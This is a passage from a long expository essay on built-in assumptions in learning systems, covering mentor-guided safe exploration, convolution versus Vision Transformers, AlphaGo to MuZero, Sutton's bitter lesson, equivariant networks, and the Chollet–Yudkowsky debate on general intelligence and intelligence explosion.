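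Prior knowledge also helps. If the agent knows which actions are disastrous, or knows one policy that is safe, it can explore within those limits. Someone who knew the left door was safe would have no difficulty with the two-door problem. But such knowledge is a specific assumption about the environment, much like what Cosmides and Tooby thought animals must inherit about dangers that kill on the first mistake.

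The agent can also get that knowledge from someone else. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. The more it expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. Because it starts with finite uncertainty, it can learn only a finite amount, so the probability of handing over control falls to zero. They proved that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor in any computable environment, provided its hypotheses include the mentor's policy and how far ahead it looks does not grow without limit.

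They tested Mentee on a grid of 100 squares, some of which gave rewards while others were traps that deducted 30 points every turn forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor, and more than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of turns. The guarantee covers only Mentee's exploration, so Mentee could still walk into a trap while following its own plan.

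The mentor does not have to be good at the task. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy in which the agent learns to act optimally if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The result assumes that the number of possible situations is limited and that the agent can meet each one many times.

Plaut and colleagues removed this limit. Their agent asks for help when its situation is too unlike the earlier ones in which the mentor chose the action it is considering. They measure how far the agent's total reward falls short of what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so the shortfall includes losses from every turn the agent spends behind the wrong door. Under some technical assumptions, they prove that both the shortfall and the number of requests for help grow more slowly than the number of turns, so the average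 shortfall per turn goes to zero and the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient.

This can be very slow. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, both quantities grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T turns. Ignoring constant factors, a million turns would require about 32,000 requests when n is 1, but about 530,000 when n is 10. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not yet practical, and suggest that giving the agent some data in advance could reduce requests.

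Their central assumption is that an action safe in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. For example, a doctor can usually treat a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray like a 3 mm spot. The agent must also measure similarity accurately, which remains a major open problem. In Legg and Hutter's banknote game, the thirteenth note looks exactly like the twelfth, so an agent that judged similarity by the notes alone would answer "Yes" without asking for help.

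## 2012 to 2026: neural networks with less built-in structure

An agent that compares a new X-ray with earlier ones needs some idea of which differences matter. For images, engineers long built in part of that idea through convolution. In 2012 a convolutional network from the University of Toronto won an annual image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and such networks dominated computer vision for the rest of the decade. Researchers have since removed convolution and other built-in assumptions from several leading systems, often with better results, but they have also found problems where the assumptions still help.

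### What convolution assumes

Each unit in a neural network multiplies numbers from the previous layer by weights, which training adjusts, and adds up the results. In a fully connected layer, every unit has its own weight for every input. Suppose a layer turns a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into 64 feature maps of the same size, each showing where a feature such as a vertical edge appears. The image contains 150,528 numbers (a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel) and the layer has about 3.2 million units, so a fully connected layer would need about 480 billion weights.

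Convolution is based on the assumption that nearby pixels matter most, so each unit receives only the 3 by 3 square of pixels around its position. This requires 27 weights per unit, or 87 million for the layer. Convolution is also based on the assumption that position does not matter, so all the units in a feature map share the same 27 weights. This reduces the layer's total to 1,728 weights, 27 for each of its 64 feature maps.

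Neither assumption is exactly true. The sky is usually at the top of a photograph, and recognising a face can depend on pixels that are far apart. Later layers partly make up for this by combining features from wider areas.

A convolutional network's advantage depends on these assumptions, and that advantage disappears if someone rearranges the pixels of every image by the same permutation. The nine pixels under a filter then come from unrelated parts of the original picture, and from a different set of places each time the filter moves. A fully connected network learns as well as before, because its weights start out random and it doesn't matter which pixel goes with which weight.

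The shuffled images contain as much information as the originals. Writing down the permutation takes about 710,000 bits, less than the 1.2 million in a single uncompressed image. The limit on the total regret of Solomonoff's predictor would therefore rise by only about 710,000 bits, however many images followed. But a person looking at the shuffled images would see noise.

### Images without convolution

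Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google (2020) tested whether image recognition needs convolution. Their paper, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches of, for example, 16 by 16 pixels and processes them as a language model processes words. Its main operation, attention, lets every patch draw on every other patch. The network adds a position code to each patch, but has to learn during training which codes belong to neighbouring patches. Rearranging whole patches in the same way in every image would therefore make no difference to its training, although rearranging single pixels across the image would. The design still treats the pixels within a patch as a unit and applies some of the same weights to every patch.

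Dosovitskiy and his colleagues trained Vision Transformers on three collections of labelled images, then trained them further on ImageNet, the collection used in the 2012 contest, and measured how often the models classified images correctly.

| First training set | Images | Base model (86 million weights) | Large model (307 million weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 77.9% | 76.5% |
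| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| JFT-300M (Google's own) | 303 million | 84.2% | 87.1% |

When trained only on ImageNet, the larger transformer did worse than the smaller one, and both did worse than ResNets, the standard convolutional networks of the time. With the larger collections, the transformers overtook the ResNets. To find where the ranking reversed, the team trained both kinds of network on random subsets of JFT-300M, using the same settings throughout. On 9 million images, a transformer did much worse than a ResNet that required similar computation, but on 90 million or more it did better. After training on the full collection, the best transformer reached 88.6% on ImageNet and the best ResNet 87.5%, although the ResNet used about four times as much computation.

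The transformers had also learned some of what convolution assumes. After training, neighbouring patches had similar position codes, as did patches in the same row or column, and part of the attention in the early layers was limited to nearby patches. The team also built hybrids, which ran the image through convolutional layers before the transformer. Small hybrids did slightly better than small pure transformers, but the advantage disappeared in large models. One of the largest hybrids and a transformer that used a similar amount of computation both scored 87.12%.

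The coin predictors described earlier show how more data can reverse a ranking. Over 100 tosses, always giving heads a probability of 0.8 took about three fewer bits than Laplace's rule when that was the true probability, and about 29 more when the coin was fair. Over 10,000 tosses, it would take only about seven fewer bits in the first case, but about 3,200 more in the second. The benefit of a true assumption grows very slowly because a flexible learner soon discovers the same thing from the data, whereas the loss from a false assumption that the learner cannot give up grows in proportion to the number of tosses.

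Convolution's assumptions are nearly true, which would explain why they help a network trained on a million images but limit one trained on a hundred million. If so, convolution should work better in a field with only a few thousand labelled images, such as the study of a rare disease, unless the network can first train on a large collection of other images.

Even with convolution, a network's output can depend on where something appears in an image. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) measured how far networks depart from the symmetries they are supposed to have, and traced much of the error to aliasing, the distortion that occurs when a grid is too coarse for the detail it records. Model size, the amount of data and the training method could affect the size of the error more than the architecture did. But all the kinds of network tested departed further from the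 symmetries on new images than on their training images.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Researchers removed the built-in knowledge from programs that play board games in stages. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks to suggest moves and estimate who was winning, and a tree search to look ahead. The networks first learned to imitate human experts and then improved through self-play.

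AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, used no human games and began with random moves. Its search, which looked several moves ahead, usually chose better moves than the network alone, so the network trained to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game. The improved network then made the next search stronger. Silver's *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports that AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. It had trained for three days and played about five million games against itself, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). The blogger acolyer (2017), in a summary with the same title as the paper, gives AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,185 after 40 days, compared with 3,739 for the version that defeated Lee. A gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about three games in four. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo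 Zero in his reply to Chollet a few weeks after its publication.

AlphaGo Zero still had a good deal of knowledge about Go built in. It was given the rules, and its convolutional network suited a game in which stones affect their neighbours in the same way all over the board. Its training also turned every position into eight examples by rotating and reflecting it, which changes nothing important in Go.

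Later that year, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, which dropped the symmetries because chess and shogi (Japanese chess) don't have them. For instance, pawns move only forwards. AlphaZero used the same network design and nearly the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, but the team trained a separate copy for each game. Each copy played 100 games against a leading program.

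| Game | Training time | Games of self-play | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero (three-day version) | 60 | – | 40 |

The short training times depended on 5,000 specialised processors that generated the games. Stockfish contained decades of human chess knowledge, including a library of openings and rules about king safety and pawn structure. It examined 70 million positions a second, while AlphaZero examined 80,000 and relied on its network to choose them.

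*Learning to Play* (2026) notes that AlphaZero slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero without using Go's symmetries, and calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game player can be both general and strong. But AlphaZero had played about four times as many games as AlphaGo Zero, and its designers had also changed other parts of the program, so the match does not show that the symmetries were worthless.

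Silver and his colleagues listed what was still built into AlphaZero. The designers gave it the complete rules, which its search used to work out the position after each move and to recognise the end of a game. The form of its inputs and outputs reflected the grid of the board, the ways pieces move and special rules such as castling. The designers also set a maximum length for games and scaled the amount of random exploration to the usual number of legal moves.

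When the AlphaZero team replaced the structured description of chess and shogi moves with a plain list, training was slightly slower but the final strength was almost the same. Convolution also worked in chess, although a queen can cross the whole board in one move and the rules for pawns depend on where they stand. If each layer passes information one square further, seven layers are enough to cross a chessboard, and AlphaZero's network had many more.

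*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which searches possible moves without using the rules of the game. One part of its network turns the current position into a list of numbers. A second part uses that list and a possible move to predict the immediate reward and a new list. A third part uses any such list to predict the best next moves and the final result. MuZero looks ahead by applying the second part repeatedly. The lists don't have to describe a real board, as long as the predictions of rewards, moves and results are accurate.

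MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Its learned model of Go was good enough for searches a hundred times longer than those used in training. The same method also worked on 57 Atari video games, training separately on each for about 12 hours. On a scale where human testers score 100%, its median score was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for the best earlier system. But it used 20 billion frames of experience per game, more than ten years of continuous play at normal speed. A version designed to use less data had a median score of 731% after 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play.

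| System | Human games | Symmetries of Go | Rules in the search | Convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AlphaGo Zero | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AlphaZero | no | no | yes | yes |
| MuZero | no | no | no | yes |

Even MuZero received a list of the legal moves in the current position, and it needed a working copy of each game to practise on. Its model allowed only one result for each move in a given position, and Schrittwieser and his colleagues did not apply it to games with hidden information, such as poker. MuZero could also explore safely because it could lose millions of games without harm.

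### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, concludes from this kind of history that general methods that can use more computation win in the end, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He describes a pattern in which researchers build their knowledge of a subject into a program, which always helps at first but later stops helping and even gets in the way. Then someone with the opposite approach, based on large amounts of search and learning, makes the breakthrough.

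Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a speech-recognition competition sponsored by a US defence research agency in the 1970s, programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that used less of this knowledge and more computation. Sutton writes that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run". He recommends that designers build in only methods for discovering structure, and leave out things such as space, objects, other agents and symmetries.

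Sutton is describing a historical tendency and does not claim that a learner can do without assumptions. The no free lunch theorems rule out that stronger claim, but they are compatible with his, since a method that learns well from photographs, speech and Go positions can still fail on patternless data. The Vision Transformer, which appeared a year and a half later, fits his pattern well. Sutton had credited modern computer vision to convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", and the transformer then did better with most of that removed. (Other researchers have tried to explain why one kind of network suits so many kinds of data by a shared preference for simplicity.)

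Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, popularised a stronger version. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) argues that clever plans to program understanding into a machine always do worse than a larger network with more computation and training data. It repeats a joke by Frederick Jelinek, a pioneer of speech recognition, that his system improved every time he fired a linguist. But it concedes that evolution may sometimes succeed by fixing behaviour in advance, as with the instincts of migrating birds.

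Sutton's chess example is weaker than he suggests. He presents Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov as a win for search over human knowledge, but Silver and his colleagues explain that Deep Blue and similar programs judged positions by features that grandmasters had chosen. Large-scale search beat programs that relied more on human knowledge, but still needed some of that knowledge. AlphaZero, which didn't use such features, came twenty years later.

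A more serious objection is that computation gets cheaper but data may not. In Go, more computing power provides more data, because a program can play more games against itself and the rules always give the correct result. But more computing power does not produce more patients with a rare disease. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that general methods have kept winning for 70 years, but asks what range of problems this holds for and suspects that a different bitter lesson may apply outside it.

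Sutton's argument also treats assumptions that may be wrong the same way as assumptions that are exactly true. A grandmaster's beliefs about how he evaluates a position may be incomplete or wrong, so they will eventually limit a program that has to follow them. The laws of mechanics, however, are the same in every direction. By the reasoning about coins, building in an assumption that is exactly true should never hold a learner back, though the advantage may become too small to justify the effort.

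### Symmetry at scale

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues tested such an assumption in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024). A network f is equivariant to a transformation g if f(g·x) = g·f(x). For example, if a network is equivariant to rotations, rotating its input rotates its output in the same way. The task was to predict how three to ten solid objects would move as they fell and collided, given their positions at two moments. The researchers compared an ordinary transformer with one equivariant to rotations, translations and reflections, and gave both essentially unlimited simulated data.

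A symmetric network can be ten times better when data are scarce, and here it was still better when there were enough data for an ordinary network to learn the symmetry. Over a thousandfold range of computing budgets, the equivariant transformer's error was about half that of the ordinary one. According to a curve fitted by Brehmer and his colleagues, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its own error. Even with unlimited data, computation is limited, and a network without the symmetry has to use some of it to learn that a falling cube behaves the same way whichever direction it faces.

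It is less clear that the advantage would last at much larger scales. The formulas they fitted for the lowest achievable error, where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, are

ordinary: 1.03 / C^0.268  equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236.

The ordinary transformer's error falls slightly faster than the equivariant network's as the compute budget grows. According to the formulas, its disadvantage shrinks from a factor of 2.3 at the smallest budget, 10¹⁶ operations, to 1.8 at the largest, 10¹⁹, and would disappear at around 10²⁷. But the exponents are uncertain enough that the disadvantage might not be shrinking at all. The largest language models of 2024 used about 10²⁵ operations, a million times the experiment's largest budget. Comparing the networks by operations also favors the equivariant one, which ran less efficiently on existing hardware.

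On a small data set, the ordinary transformer could learn as much from each example as the equivariant transformer did if it trained for thousands of passes with data augmentation, which means randomly rotating, shifting and reflecting the examples. With unlimited data and a single pass, augmentation made no difference.

Both transformers had some built-in structure. They treated each object as rigid and moved and turned it as a whole, which had substantially improved accuracy in early tests. Networks designed more specifically for this task still did better than either.

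The symmetry also held only because of how Brehmer and his colleagues set up the problem. Objects fall downwards, so rotating a scene without rotating gravity changes what happens next. They gave the networks the direction of gravity as an input and rotated it along with the objects. Without that input, a network that treated every direction alike could not predict which way objects fall.

AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs released in 2024 to predict the shapes of proteins and the molecules that bind to them, does not have the rotational symmetry that was built into its predecessor's network. According to Brehmer and his colleagues, AlphaFold 3's developers found no benefit in an equivariant network and chose an ordinary one with data augmentation. The developers of an earlier system for predicting the shapes of small molecules had made the same choice.

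This supports Sutton's advice about networks more than his advice about knowledge. AlphaFold 3's developers still taught the system that a protein's orientation doesn't matter, but through the training examples. They had to know which symmetries hold. Rotating a protein gives another view of the same molecule, but reflecting it gives a molecule that living things almost never make, because natural proteins consist of amino acids of one handedness. A system trained on reflected proteins would learn something false about biology, however flexible its network.

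Brehmer and his colleagues cite other fields in which equivariant networks have improved results, including particle physics, medical imaging, robotics and the study of forces between atoms. *Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) found both a benefit and a drawback to building in a symmetry. It trains a network to help estimate averages over complicated probability distributions by drawing samples from a simpler distribution and correcting for the difference. One version of the network treats a problem and an enlarged copy of it in the same way. This version did better on altered problems than a version without the symmetry, but somewhat worse on the family of problems it had trained on. The paper suggests that the version without the symmetry had learned the typical scale of its training problems, which helped until the problems changed.

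## 2017 to 2019: Chollet and Yudkowsky on whether intelligence is general

A few weeks after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, Chollet published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an AI slightly better than people at designing AI builds a better one, which builds a better one still, and so on until AI is far more intelligent than humans. Chollet's argument against it depended on the claim that no mind is general. Yudkowsky, who had coined the term "seed AI" in 1998 for the first machine in such a series, answered the essay passage by passage.

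### Chollet's essay

The MIRI reply quotes Chollet as writing that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence". He inferred this from the no free lunch theorem, and concluded that intelligence only makes sense relative to a particular problem. In his view, a person is good at the problem of being a person, just as an octopus is good at the problem of being an octopus.

To show how specialised people are, Chollet imagined a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea. He doubted that it would learn to use eight limbs or survive for more than a few days. A human brain expects hands that can grab, a mouth that can suck and eyes in a head that moves, and he thought it needs those expectations to begin controlling a body.

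He also thought that much of what we call human intelligence lies outside the brain. He wrote that children who grow up in the wild without other people never develop this intelligence and cannot learn language when they return, though he admitted that the evidence is scarce. A gifted person 10,000 years ago would have known a single language of fewer than 5,000 words and would never have learned to read. On this view, improving an AI's "brain" is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt, which produces nothing extra if the rest of the factory stays the same.

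These arguments are largely independent. The theorem concerns all possible problems, while the octopus and feral children examples concern what one species can learn, so Chollet could be right about the second even if he is wrong about the first.

### A ladder of predictors

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Quickies*, called the theorem trivial and wrote that citing it to prove anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". Yudkowsky went into more detail and worked through the simplest case, a learner that predicts coin flips.

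Yudkowsky agrees that no predictor does well on every sequence, because giving more probability to one sequence leaves less for the others. But he argues that we can still rank predictors by how many kinds of structured environment they can learn. The lowest in his ranking is a rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73. Laplace's rule of succession ranks higher because it can learn any frequency of heads. A human ranks above that because they would notice that a sequence repeats heads, tails, tails. Solomonoff's predictor ranks highest.

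The table gives the log loss of four predictors, in bits, over 100 flips. The last predictor is slightly more like the human than Laplace's rule is. It puts half its weight on Laplace's rule and divides the other half equally among the 2,046 possible blocks of one to ten flips, each repeated forever. In the first three columns, the flips don't follow a repeating pattern.

| Predictor | 73 heads | 7 heads | 50 heads | HTT repeated |
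|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Always 0.73 | 84 | 179 | 117 | 140 |
| Laplace's rule | 87 | 41 | 103 | 96 |
| Laplace's rule plus repeating blocks | 88 | 42 | 104 | 10 |

If a coin lands heads 73 times in 100 flips, a fixed rule that gives heads a 73% chance loses only three bits fewer than Laplace's rule. If it lands heads 7 times instead, the same fixed rule loses 138 bits more than Laplace's rule and 79 more than a constant 50-50 guess. Generality adds little loss in this example. With a fair coin, Laplace's rule loses three bits more than a 50-50 guess. Preparing for 2,046 further patterns adds one more bit, but saves 85 bits when one of those patterns occurs.

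The same numbers illustrate the no free lunch theorem. Laplace's rule beats a 50-50 guess only when there are at most 39 heads or at least 61, which covers about 3.5% of all possible sequences, and it does worse on the other 96.5%. But it never does worse by more than about three bits, and on a hundred heads in a row it does better by 93. Counting wins and losses over all sequences obscures this, because it weights a sequence that looks like coin tosses the same as one that somebody might have a reason to predict.

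Yudkowsky is right, then, that the theorem doesn't rule out a useful kind of generality in a world with regularities. He also puts AlphaGo Zero on his ladder of generality, between Laplace's rule and a human being, and sees no sharp break anywhere from Laplace to Solomonoff. But neither AlphaGo Zero nor Laplace's rule is simply more general than the other, because AlphaGo Zero can't estimate the bias of a coin and Laplace's rule can't play Go.

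The ladder also leaves out computing time. Yudkowsky says that a Solomonoff predictor would do well in any environment whose program is much shorter than the available data. Such environments include a cipher with a 128-bit key, which no feasible learner could predict. And the ladder ranks only predictors, so a higher rung does not help an agent that faces the two doors.

### A human brain in an octopus's body

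Yudkowsky answered the octopus example by comparing the motor cortex with two coin predictors. One always gives heads a probability of 0.73, while the other starts at 0.73 but can learn. The second uses Laplace's rule with a prior equivalent to 73 heads and 27 tails, so after n flips with h heads, its estimate is (73 + h)/(100 + n).

Suppose both predict flips of a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. The second predictor's estimate falls to 0.40 after 100 flips, 0.13 after 1,000 and 0.077 after 10,000. Over the first 1,000 flips it loses about 530 bits, compared with 372 for Laplace's rule without the misleading start and 1,789 for the fixed rule. The extra loss from the misleading start levels off at about 194 bits, while the fixed rule keeps losing 1.4 bits per flip more than necessary.

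If the bias is correct, never revising it barely improves predictions. Over 100 flips with 73 heads, the rule fixed at 0.73 loses 84.1 bits, the one that starts at 0.73 but can learn loses 84.6, and the one that starts without that assumption loses 87.3. Starting with the correct assumption therefore saves 2.7 bits, and never revising it saves only another half a bit. An animal might still have fixed circuits because they could take fewer resources to grow than circuits that learn, but probably not because they predict better.

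Yudkowsky doubts that the motor cortex's kind of bias matters much, because the rest of the mind may be able to compensate if the motor cortex can't adapt. He expects that people at a console could learn to control an octopus-like robot by deliberate practice, much as they learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes. They could also train a neural network to control the arms, using Chollet's own Keras library. Our ancestors never needed a motor cortex that could handle any body. If they had sometimes found themselves in randomly generated bodies, he expects that we would already have one.

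The cars and aeroplanes are weaker evidence than he suggests, since engineers designed the controls to suit human hands and feet. These vehicles show that people can change an environment to fit themselves. That ability is very useful and probably explains more of our success than flexible muscles do, but it differs from learning to live in an octopus's body, where Chollet's newborn would have no console and nobody to build one.

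The same is true of Yudkowsky's favourite example, the Moon. He argues that people can walk there, and octopuses can't, because past experience is still a guide to the future there. But a person on the Moon also wears a suit full of the Earth's air. Although human bodies did not adapt to a vacuum, human reasoning did, because it had already learned enough about vacuums to design the suit.

### Feral children and missing experience

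Chollet inferred from feral children that intelligence depends on culture. Yudkowsky accepts that a child needs other people, but denies that this shows how much information the child gets from them. He again draws a comparison with the visual cortex, which depends on light. If one ancestral child in ten had grown up in total darkness, he argues, we would probably have evolved a visual system that could wire itself without light. For instance, the retina could have sent simple made-up shapes to the brain until real ones arrived. Human children have always grown up among people, so natural selection did not favor an ability to develop basic habits of thought alone.

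Evolution's failure to produce something also doesn't show that nobody could design it. No animal has steel bones or wheels, because no series of small useful changes leads to them, but engineers use both steel and wheels. This refutes Chollet's inference but doesn't establish an alternative. A child raised by wolves might lack a small trigger or a vast body of knowledge, and neither argument lets us tell which.

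Yudkowsky also accepts as a mathematical truth that a learner with a broad prior needs some experience to master a specific problem. But he argues that this doesn't mean it needs a lot of experience, such as thirty years instead of three days. He sees no problem if an AI takes three days to learn to use an octopus's body.

This is a good reply to an argument that only shows the amount is above zero, but it gives no reason to expect the amount to be small. The three days come from AlphaGo Zero, which played about five million games in that time. If each attempt at moving an octopus's arms took a minute, five million attempts would take nine and a half years. A simulator would shorten this, and Yudkowsky imagines a "MotorCortex Zero" that practises on randomly generated bodies until it can quickly learn to control any of them. Whether it could then control a real octopus would depend on how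 well the simulator matched real muscles and water.

### Geniuses and chimpanzees

Chollet had another argument for the importance of circumstances. If the brain were what limited us, people with exceptionally high IQs would live exceptional lives and solve problems everyone else thought unsolvable, but mostly they don't. Aaronson replied by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein.

Yudkowsky's longer answer is that people differ too little for the comparison to reveal much. Suppose a new mental ability needs ten genes, and half the population carries each of them. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the combination. Members of a species therefore tend to share the same complex abilities, and even Einstein had much the same ones as anyone else, in a brain of about the same size. He considers chimpanzees a better comparison. An argument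 that environment limits every mind should also apply to them, yet people reached the Moon even though the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets.

Yudkowsky also denies that a civilisation always achieves more than one mind can. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in an online forum and were led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky concludes that human brains combine badly, because speech carries so little information between them.

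Boaz Barak, another computer scientist, took a middle position. He agreed with Chollet that the people who changed history seldom did so through intelligence alone. He pointed to William James Sidis, a child prodigy who had a rather sad life. But he disagreed with Chollet's claim that science advances at a steady pace. He thought it was accelerating, because each discovery provides tools for the next, and he expected better tools, rather than artificial geniuses, to keep it accelerating. Aaronson found "some valuable critiques" in Chollet's essay but nothing close to a proof that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He thought Chollet's certainty was as unwarranted as that of Ray Kurzweil, the best-known prophet of such an explosion.

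Much of this concerns whether a better mind would get much more done in the same surroundings, which is a separate question from whether intelligence is general. Chollet uses the factory to argue that it would not. That could be true even of a mind able to learn any environment, if it had to wait for slow experiments. It can also be false of a narrow mind, since a chess computer can beat human players under the same rules.

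### What AlphaGo Zero was evidence for

Before Chollet's essay appeared, Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, had used the Go program in an older argument with the economist Robin Hanson about whether a single AI system could quickly outgrow the rest of the world. As Yudkowsky remembered it, Hanson thought a system's basic design matters less than its accumulated knowledge of each field and the many specialised parts that different companies would build. If so, an AI could become broadly capable only slowly, one field at a time.

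AlphaGo Zero looked like a counterexample, because it had become stronger without using the Go knowledge that people had built up over centuries. Computer Go had taken two years to progress from programs that were no threat to professionals to ones that no professional could beat. Yudkowsky admitted that AlphaGo was not a general AI, and that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself. But he pointed out that people also had all the information they needed to work out Go, and it still took them centuries.

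Hanson replied that computer science has long had simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He argued that most real problems need complicated combinations of such tools, and that the human brain, the broadest system we know of, also appears to be complicated. In his view, AlphaGo Zero was one more simple tool, so it was hardly evidence either way about breadth. He had estimated that, at past rates of progress averaged over all fields, AI might need centuries to reach the human level.

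AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* lists some things that would change his mind, including a single large innovation that makes a big difference to a system's performance and evidence that human brains differ from those of other primates in some important design feature.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his forecasts about AI, commented under Yudkowsky's post that much of it could equally describe GPT-2 and GPT-3. With an ordinary transformer and a great deal of computing power, they beat all sorts of more specialised algorithms without any further training for the task. This counts against Hanson's view that breadth requires many separately built parts. But it also supports his emphasis on accumulated knowledge, because the language models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned from no human games. AlphaGo Zero could learn by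 self-play because Go has a rule for deciding who won, but there is no such rule for most of what people know, and no way yet to relearn it all by self-play.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Two years after the exchange, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) now accepted that the no free lunch theorem averages uniformly over all problems, and that the problems in our universe are not uniformly distributed. He kept the weaker conclusion that a learner must make assumptions about its data. He also rejected both traditional pictures of the mind, as a collection of evolved programs and as a blank slate. He argued that the assumptions people are born with allow them to learn so much so quickly.

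Chollet's main complaint was that AI researchers confuse skill with intelligence. Someone who plays chess well must have learned it, so a person's skill is evidence that they can learn other things. A machine can have the skill without the ability to learn, because its designers can put their own knowledge into it or give it unlimited practice. He imagined a simple program that stores every situation it has encountered in a table, together with the right response, and responds to a new situation by looking up the nearest one. With enough data it could master any video game, but it would still have almost no ability to handle anything new. He thought the leading game-playing programs of the time were not much better. OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2, had practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years. Within days of its release to the public, ordinary players had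 found reliable ways to beat it.

He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The definition always refers to a particular scope of tasks, and it takes account of the system's priors, its experience and how far each task goes beyond its training. In symbols,

I = Avg_T [ ω θ Σ_C p(C) × GD / (P + E) ].

The average is over the tasks T in the scope. θ is the level of skill that counts as solving a task, and ω is the value the evaluator places on solving it. The sum is over the courses of training C that bring the system to that level, each weighted by its probability p(C). P, E and GD are fractions of the Kolmogorov complexity of the shortest program that solves the task. P is the part of that program the system contains before training. E is the relevant information the system gets from training, including anything it had to see again because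 it didn't absorb it the first time. GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the part that would still be missing if one had both the untrained system and the simplest program that handles the training examples perfectly.

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, and three systems learn to solve it equally well. The first starts with 200 of those bits and learns the other 800 in training. If half of the solution goes beyond the simplest program for the training examples, the generalisation difficulty is 0.5 and the system scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.8), or 0.5. The second has the same start but has to see everything twice, so it scores 0.5/(0.2 + 1.6), or 0.28. Engineers have built 900 bits into the third, which learns the last 100. Because it lacked only a tenth of the solution, its generalisation difficulty is at most 0.1, and so is its score. By the same reasoning, a predictor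 fixed at 0.73 scores 0, even when 0.73 is the right prediction for the coin.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with labelled points on a line. The point at −0.75 is False and the point at 0.15 is True. A very short rule, "True if the number is above zero", fits both but mislabels a third point at −0.1, which is True. A longer program that stores the first two points and copies the label of the nearer one gets the third right. He concludes that being ready for the future can require keeping more than the simplest summary of the past.

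That is reasonable advice, but the example depends on the label he chose. If the third point had been False, the short rule would have been right and the longer program wrong. This is the no free lunch theorem with two labellings. The criticism also only partly applies to Solomonoff's predictor, because it keeps every program that fits the data, not only the shortest.

Like Legg and Hutter's measure, the definition is uncomputable. Chollet offered it as a useful way of thinking about intelligence, not as the only correct definition, and published a set of visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to put it into practice. He noted that the definition could also account for the computing time, energy or risk involved in learning. Risk would matter a great deal in an environment with traps, where the most efficient learner might die sooner than less efficient ones.

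A fair comparison between people and machines also requires both to start with similar assumptions. Chollet took the human assumptions from the theory of core knowledge, which holds that babies already have expectations about objects, agents, small numbers and space. For example, they expect a solid object to keep existing when it is out of sight and not to pass through another. He thought that designers of general AI should build these expectations in, which was the opposite of what Sutton had recommended a few months earlier.

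### How general people are

In his 2019 paper, Chollet calls human intelligence general in a limited sense but not universal, a word he reserves for the ability to handle any task that anyone could practically tackle in our universe. He compares human intelligence to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved on the African savanna, but people can climb Everest, swim the English Channel and play basketball. A person who is good at one sport is often good at others, so we can sensibly speak of general fitness. But a human body would fail almost anywhere in the universe, including on the surface of Venus and in interstellar space. Chollet thinks the mind, too, can do far more than evolution prepared it for but is still highly specialised.

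Chollet's best evidence is a pair of puzzles. People can quickly find a route close to the shortest one through a small number of points on a flat surface. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. The two tasks are almost the same in form, but the first resembles finding one's way across country. People are also good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three, and cannot do it in four.

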